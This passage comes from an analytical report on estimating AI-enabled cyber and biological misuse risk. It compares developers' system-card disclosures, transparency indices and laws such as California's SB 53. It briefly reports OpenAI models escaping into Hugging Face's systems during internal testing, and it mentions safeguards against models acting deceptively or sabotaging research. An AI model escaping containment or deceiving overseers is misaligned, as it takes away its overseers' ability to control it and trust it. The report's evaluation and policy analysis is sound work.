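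Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and selected seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks. They used records of past breaches and a study of experts' cost estimates to find bottlenecks in these attacks. They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges related to those bottlenecks, and it solved 11. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that models of that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale.

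That ranking no longer held by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was far better at exploiting flaws than at avoiding detection in Irregular's tests. The two sets of challenges differ, but exploitation has clearly become much easier for models, and defenders who relied on a list of bottlenecks from early 2025 would focus on the wrong areas.

DeepMind's framework is meant to produce a score for how much a model lowers an attacker's costs. The published results are success rates and a chart of potential savings at each stage of an attack, and converting them into such a score would take several more steps. For example, a model that solves a challenge within 30 commands might save an expert ten minutes or a month. The framework is useful for deciding what to test and defend, but it cannot show whether a release would cause $10 million or $10 billion in losses.

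### Worms and pathogens

The most detailed estimate of 2026, in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), covers a single kind of catastrophe, caused by malware that spreads by itself and destroys or encrypts data. Halstead and Righetti estimate that two such worms in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, respectively. Both worms relied on exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits" because they spread without any action by users, give the attacker extensive control and work on widely used software. They consider developing such an exploit the main bottleneck for a would-be attacker.

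They divided attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class i, they multiplied the chance of being able to launch a worm by the chance of being willing to, which gives a yearly probability pᵢ. Then

expected damage from the first attack = [1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₅)] × damage.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one class attacks. Adding the probabilities instead would double-count years with two attacks. The marginal risk is the result with AI minus the result without it.

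In the AI scenario, a hypothetical test shows that access to a model lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and anyone can download the model without safeguards. Under these conditions, the risk model gives roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year in additional expected damage. Halstead and Righetti also asked experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the overall risk directly. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

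The model's estimate may be too low because it treats everyone in a class as equally capable, so the 25% applies to the class as a whole. But if ten moderately skilled hackers were willing to release a worm, and each independently had a 25% chance of being able to, there would be a 94% chance that at least one could. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate factor for the number of attackers might have been better.

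In the survey, which ended in January 2026, the median expert expected models to reach this level in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both forecasts conservative because of Claude Mythos, and they think a downloadable Mythos without safeguards might reach this level. But the downloadable model Kimi K3 achieved no full exploits on ExploitBench, so the billions in estimated losses are best read as a warning about a possible future release, not as an estimate of current losses.

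Righetti had earlier taken a similar approach to biology in GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, which uses historical cases, expert estimates and forecasting to estimate the risk of attack from an increase in the number of science graduates able to synthesise pathogens. Laboratory trials have struggled to measure that increase, so any estimate of deaths based on it would be uncertain too. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* proposes an automated metric to connect biology tests with real-world risk, but the metric would still need good evidence about what novices can do.

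### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

No data directly connect Cybench scores to the success rates of ransomware gangs, so experts have to guess at the relationship. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their benchmarks tests movement through a network well, although a few Cybench tasks involve several servers. They linked ransom size to Cybench because its cryptography tasks might indicate how well an attacker can encrypt files, but they note that ransom payments probably have little to do with either benchmark. Uplift trials would provide more direct evidence, but nobody can run one with elite state attackers or with models that do not exist yet.

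The experts' estimates varied far more for the number of attackers and the amount of damage, which have no upper limit, than for probabilities. One expert's estimate for attackers with AI was only a third of the baseline without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of ability. In the worm survey, respondents broadly agreed on the size of the overall risk but disagreed about how willing states would be to attack and how capable mid-level groups are.

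The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is weak evidence that they were right, since all five were the same model with different instructions. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The estimated loss is calculated by multiplying such quantities, so if the simulated experts put the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human figure, the estimated loss would be an eighth as large.

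### Rare disasters, defenders and adaptation

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events account for much of the total. The 2017 worm WannaCry stopped spreading after seven hours because it contained an accidental kill switch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worse versions of that year's worms could have caused about $100 billion in damage. Even past losses are disputed. One dataset attributes $67 billion to the 2004 MyDoom worm, a figure they consider much too high.

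Steady losses and rare disasters can produce the same average annual loss, but an insurer or government would prepare for them very differently. The ranges in SaferAI's results describe uncertainty about that average, not how much losses vary from year to year, so they do not show which pattern is closer to the truth. Murray and colleagues suggest estimating extreme losses separately.

Their model also holds defences constant, on the grounds that attackers tend to adopt AI sooner. For worms, Halstead and Righetti expect the balance to change over time. AI can help a software company find a flaw and write a patch, but it does less to get users to install the patch. They think that for widely used software, 90% of patches are probably in place within two weeks to three months of release. A new AI model would therefore increase the risk during those first months. After about 6 to 12 months,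 software that companies had tested with AI before release would start to replace older versions, and in the longer term the risk could rise or fall.

The SaferAI figures also don't account for safeguards, because the researchers assume that attackers can use all of a model's capabilities. This assumption is reasonable for a downloadable model but probably too pessimistic for a hosted one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes another approach that combines evidence about threats with evidence about how well safeguards work.

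How people respond to successful attacks is the hardest thing for these estimates to capture. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* pointed out that very profitable attacks would attract many more attackers, while heavy losses would push companies to improve their defences. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the biggest drawback of their models is probably that they are static. They could add links between the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link with even less evidence.

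### Whether precise figures help

SaferAI's main argument for using numbers comes from nuclear safety. In 1975, the US nuclear regulator published WASH-1400, the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the regulator partly rejected them in 1979. But WASH-1400 had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. The regulator later set a benchmark for how often a reactor's core should be damaged, at less than once in 10,000 years of operation.

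Supporters also argue that explicit assumptions can be checked, and the ransomware baseline is an example. To estimate attempts from past attacks, the researchers assumed about 35 successes per group each year and divided by a success rate of 10%, which gave 350 attempts. In their own model, the success rate is 6.4%, which would imply about 550. They also had two other estimates, 150 and 400, and settled on 200. A reader can find this inconsistency and calculate how much it matters, which would not be possible if the researchers had reported only a verdict of "moderate risk".

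Critics reply that a dollar figure suggests more accuracy than the inputs have. The range for late-2025 models runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion, a factor of about 200, and it leaves out some uncertainty, such as whether the four factors are the right ones. Halstead and Righetti accept that people may give numerical estimates too much weight, but note that qualitative judgements can be biased too. They present their results as a guide to the order of magnitude. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

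The commenter on SaferAI's article objected that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, the disagreement must lie in how the risk model combines their answers, which the organisers chose. The commenter would rather show experts the AI model and ask them directly about annual damage, because they could then allow for adaptation and other effects that a formula omits. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts asked a broad question may each imagine a different scenario, and that a single total does not show which step contributes most to the risk. They would like to use both methods but have lacked the time and money.

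The worm study used both methods, and the results were similar in size. The direct estimates implied a three- to fivefold increase in risk. This is mildly reassuring, but the methods were not independent. The same small group of cybersecurity experts, at most eight in either round, supplied both sets of estimates after reading the same 16-page briefing. A stronger check would compare predictions with later attacks, which SaferAI has not yet done. Until someone does, such figures are better suited to comparing risks or finding the assumptions that matter most than to deciding whether a release falls below a fixed limit on losses. For example, SaferAI's range for a single ransomware scenario extends both above and below a limit of $500 million a year.

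## What developers have published at release

People outside a company usually have to judge a new code model by its system card or technical report. These documents show what the developer chose to publish on release day, but they are weaker evidence of what the developer tested, because a company can run a test without publishing the result.

### Which numbers appeared by release day

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the safety practices of nine developers, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The table below combines that comparison with OpenAI's and BigCode's own publications. The rows from Claude Opus 4.7 down are based on the institute's summaries of the developers' documents, which do not cover scams separately.

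| Model | Weights | Cyberattacks | Scams | Weapons | Can outsiders reproduce the numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI, 2021) | Closed | Findings in words | Findings in words | No | No |
| StarCoder (BigCode, 2023) | Open | Insecure code only | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (OpenAI, December 2025) | Closed | Yes | No separate test | Biology | Partly |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI, February 2026) | Closed | Yes | No separate test | Biology | Partly |
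| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | Closed | Yes | Agent tests that include fraud requests | Biology | Partly |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Closed | Yes | Not compared | Mainly biology | Partly |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Closed | Yes | Social-engineering tests | Biology and chemistry | Unclear |
| Grok 4.1 (xAI) | Closed | Yes | Not compared | Biology and chemistry | Partly |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Open | One score, not presented as a risk | Not compared | No | Partly |
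| DeepSeek V4 | Open | No | Not compared | No | Nothing to reproduce |
| Mistral Large 3 | Open | No | Not compared | No | Nothing to reproduce |
| Qwen 3.5 Max (Alibaba) | Closed | No | Not compared | No | Nothing to reproduce |

"Partly" means that at least one of the tests uses a public benchmark. An outsider can run that benchmark but usually lacks the developer's exact prompts, tools and selection of tasks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2-Codex, is typical. One of its three cyber tests, CVE-Bench, is public. The capture-the-flag challenges came from public competitions, but an OpenAI expert decided which ones counted as professional level. The third test, the cyber range, is internal.

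The leading American companies now routinely publish numbers on cyberattacks and biology, which OpenAI did not do in 2021. Scams get much less attention. Meta is the main exception in the institute's comparison. It tested Muse Spark's social-engineering skills and concluded that the model would not materially change large-scale fraud. OpenAI's fraud figures for Astra, like Anthropic's for Opus 5, come from refusal tests, not capability tests.

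Whether a benchmark result counts as a risk assessment can depend on how the developer presents it. Z.ai reported GLM-5's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of known software flaws, as a sign of the model's skill, and the Future of Life Institute did not count it as a risk assessment. Anthropic presented Opus 4.7's results on the same benchmark as evidence about cyber risk. The results are equally informative under either description, and anyone assessing GLM-5 should use its score, but Z.ai did not say what it thought the score implied for misuse.

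The blank entries matter most for DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large 3, because developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. A blank entry does not prove that the company ran no tests. The institute also does not cover every important developer. It omits Moonshot, for example, although government agencies have published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.

### What the 2025 Transparency Index found

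*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* sets a stricter standard for a smaller set of questions. Its researchers replaced most of the old indicators: 55 of the 100 are new and only nine are unchanged. They merged intentional harms, unintentional harms, limitations and trustworthiness into one group of five indicators on risk. A developer can earn one point for each of the following:

- listing the risks it considered
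- evaluating risks before release and publishing the results at release
- publishing the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the evaluation
- naming the outside organisations that tested the model before release
- naming the parties it hired to evaluate risks.

The third point is much clearer than before, since earlier editions had no firm standard for what counted as reproducible. StarCoder's test of insecure code would fit the merged risk indicator better than it fitted the old one on intentional harm. However, a point on the merged indicator no longer shows whether a developer looked at intentional harm.

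Of the 13 companies scored, 12 published capability evaluations, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) evaluated risks before release and published the results at release. Only IBM made its risk evaluation reproducible. The researchers suggest that companies publish fewer risk evaluations because capability scores help sell a model, while risk results could expose the developer to lawsuits.

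| Share of the five risk points | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | IBM |
| 60% | AI21 Labs, Anthropic, OpenAI |
| 40% | Amazon, Writer |
| 20% | DeepSeek, Google, Meta |
| 0% | Alibaba, Midjourney, Mistral, xAI |

No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its capability tests, so outsiders cannot tell how much this overlap inflated the scores. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence on how well their safeguards worked, and none of them made it reproducible.

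Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the fall in the average total score, from 58 in 2024 to about 41, as a decline in transparency. Part of the fall must come from the new indicators, several of which are deliberately harder. But there is separate evidence of a decline, since only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published earlier. The researchers released this edition in December 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to have followed by early December 2026.

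### How outside experts graded the testing

The Future of Life Institute graded companies on the quality of their risk assessment. Seven independent experts received the evidence, and the institute averaged the letter grades given by those assigned to each subject. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta got a D+, and xAI got a D-. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai failed.

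These grades are informed opinions. The institute set no fixed weights for the indicators, could not verify what companies reported, and received survey answers from only five of the nine companies. The grades are useful alongside the Transparency Index because a company can fully disclose a poor test. They also cover newer models. Meta earned only one of the five risk points for Llama 4 in 2025, but in 2026 it published detailed biological, chemical and cyber assessments of Muse Spark.

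The experts criticised even the leading companies. They found that no company had tested the flagship model under review in uplift trials with people. The institute's entry for Gemini 3.1 Pro does mention preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial, but these apparently come from Google's report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Almost no company had arranged a truly independent review of its own tests. Outside testing was more common, though developers such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind paid some of the testers. OpenAI also disclosed that outside testers had finished their work only after broad use inside the company. Results that arrive then can still inform a public release, but they come too late to prevent harm from that internal use.

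### What the law requires

Several jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary disclosure into a duty. The table compares the main rules with a draft from Shanghai.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What they must disclose, and when | Are numbers required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | All frontier developers for basic facts; those with annual revenue above $500 million for risk summaries | Public summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, before or at deployment | Not explicitly |
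| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar summaries, from January 2027 | Not explicitly |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it, for models with systemic risk | A report to the EU's AI Office before the model reaches the market | Rigorous, reproducible evaluations, but no public scores |
| Shanghai's draft standard | Nobody yet, and compliance would be voluntary | A report on test methods, errors and possible improvements | Yes |

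California law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't cover small code models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), every frontier developer must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers must add risk information. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), this includes "summaries" of the assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

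That wording does not require a success rate, a number of attempts or a confidence interval. A company could apparently comply by describing its tests in a paragraph and reporting that the model stayed below its threshold. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a system card can serve as the required report. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards already contain far more than the law requires, so the law will probably change their practice less than that of large companies that used to publish nothing.

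The law also leaves out many of the misuses people encounter most often, such as ordinary scams, because it covers only catastrophic risks. A small company that released a powerful open code model would have to publish only basic facts about it, however dangerous it was. A code model tuned from a general one needs its own report only if it counts as new or substantially modified.

Before the bill passed, legislators cut its maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The lower figure is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer large enough to owe risk summaries. The late amendments also took assessments of models used inside a company out of public view. Developers send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. OpenAI's models escaped into Hugging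 Face's systems in July 2026 during internal testing, the kind of activity these summaries cover. OpenAI did publish a description of its internal safeguards in the Astra card.

Fortune (2026) reported an early dispute over a code model, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's policy required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research once it was rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance but, as amended, exempts those made reasonably and in good faith. Ambiguous wording in a company's policy could therefore make a breach harder to prove.

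The disclosure provisions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are so close to California's that the Future of Life Institute summarizes all three together. Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, which would address one of the experts' main complaints.

The EU Code sets stricter requirements for the tests themselves. Signatories' evaluations must be at least state of the art, measure what they are supposed to measure, apply outside the test setting, and be reproducible. The Code covers models with systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that European disclosures go to regulators, whereas California's go on a public website. European officials may therefore see detailed results that independent researchers do not.

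Shanghai's draft is the only one of these texts that clearly calls for quantitative data. The cyber abuses it lists for testing include phishing emails, social engineering, malicious code, password cracking and the exploitation of flaws. China has no binding national rule on such tests, according to the institute. It is uncertain whether the draft will ever apply to DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere in the country.

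### What developers hold back, and why

Publishing everything about a misuse test would be dangerous. A complete record of a successful exploit test is a set of instructions for an attack, and a list of the questions that a biology test treats as most important could guide someone who does not know where to start. Publication can also contaminate a test, because models may train on the published questions or find the answers online. OpenAI therefore keeps some of its biology questions private and blocks a list of websites so that models cannot look up answers to its ProtocolQA questions.

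According to ZwillGen, Californian developers may legally redact their reports on four grounds: trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Redacting trade secrets protects the company, while the other three grounds protect the public, but a reader may not be able to tell which ground applies to a given redaction.

However, most of what a reader needs to interpret a score is safe to publish. The number of tasks, attempts per task, time or token limit, exact model version, treatment of refusals and margin of error do not help anyone attack a computer or grow a virus. Security is a good reason to withhold the tasks and the model's answers, but not these details. Companies' disclosures about protecting their models from theft support this view. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, eight of the 13 companies described how they do this. Anthropic and Google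 were among them, although both had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

Developers compromise in several ways. They may publish a score and a general description of the test, as OpenAI does for its cyber range, or publish a finding without the details that identify a target or pathogen, as OpenAI did for the products Astra broke into. They may also give early notice and publish the details later. OpenAI warned of Astra's possible critical cyber capabilities almost four weeks before it released the model and the full card, which gave defenders some time to prepare, though they could not yet judge the evidence.

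Precautions during testing can also affect the results. Meta ran its most sensitive biological and chemical tests of Muse Spark on isolated computers without outside tools, so it treated the scores as lower bounds.

The remaining compromise is for developers to show outside evaluators what they withhold from the public. This works best when the evaluator can publish conclusions that differ from the developer's, as Irregular did for GPT-5.3-Codex. Irregular was less impressed with the model than OpenAI was, though it still reported a notable boost for moderately skilled operators. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, so it helps to know who paid for the work and whether the developer could have stopped publication. Many developers disclose little about either.

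### Why scores from different cards are hard to compare

Comparing scores from different system cards may not reliably show whether code models became more dangerous between 2025 and 2026. In the Astra card's section on safety tests with challenging prompts, OpenAI advises that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because its policies, graders, datasets and evaluations change over time.

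A model's score on OpenAI's cyber range can change because the test has changed. OpenAI introduced the range in April 2025 with two scenarios, had five by August, and expanded and reorganised the set in November. By February 2026 there were 15. A model that could pass both original scenarios but none of the three added by August would have scored 100% in April and 40% in August. OpenAI also rebuilt its set of capture-the-flag challenges in July 2025, removing trivial ones, so a lower score after that date could reflect a harder test rather than a weaker model.

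Smaller changes to a test also make scores harder to compare. OpenAI's virology test had 350 questions in the GPT-5.2-Codex card and 322 in the Astra card. If a model had answered 175 of the original 350 correctly, it would have scored 50%. Removing 28 questions it got wrong would raise its score to 54%, and removing 28 it got right would lower it to 46%. The true effect is probably much smaller, but a difference of two or three points between the cards would be weak evidence of progress.

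Models also change after release. In the o3 card of April 2025, OpenAI cautioned that its comparison figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from the values published at launch. OpenAI repeated the warning in the GPT-5.5 card, and the Astra card has a similar one. Comparing figures within one table is still much more reliable than comparing them across cards, because OpenAI at least intends the figures in a table to show relative performance. But the table may not show how the older model performed when OpenAI decided to release it.

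Developers sometimes release a different version of a model from the one they tested. The Future of Life Institute records that Google changed Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety evaluations, though Google described all the changes. Anthropic and OpenAI released the same versions they had tested. Anthropic tried to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. The model's scores were about the same as its predecessor's, which a reader could mistake for a sign that progress had slowed.

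Published figures can also change after release. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI corrected the card's results on HealthBench, a medical test, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. It also reported updating some of its alignment tests. The dated change log is good practice, and none of the logged changes concern the misuse scores, but anyone who quotes a card should record which version they used.

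Comparisons between companies are harder still. Anthropic tested Opus 4.7 on 35 of Cybench's 40 challenges, so its score covers fewer tasks than a score on the full set. The Future of Life Institute describes that test as pass@10 in one place and gives the result as a pass@1 of 96% in another. Perhaps Anthropic ran ten attempts and averaged the results. If 96% were instead the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, each equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt would be only about 28%.

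Official ratings cannot be used to rank models from different companies, because each company uses its own scale. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached Google's alert threshold but not its critical capability level, according to the company. Meta called Muse Spark's risk moderate, Anthropic described Opus 4.7 as roughly similar to Opus 4.6, and xAI gave Grok 4.1 no rating.

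The most reliable comparisons come from one evaluator running the same tasks on several models, with the same budget and grader, at about the same time. UK AISI and Irregular do this for some cyber tests, and SRE-Bench does it for reverse engineering. Such tests cover fewer subjects than a system card, and most depend on developers granting access. For everything else, a developer could run its previous model on each new test and its new model on the previous test. This would show how much of a change in score came from the model and how much from the test.
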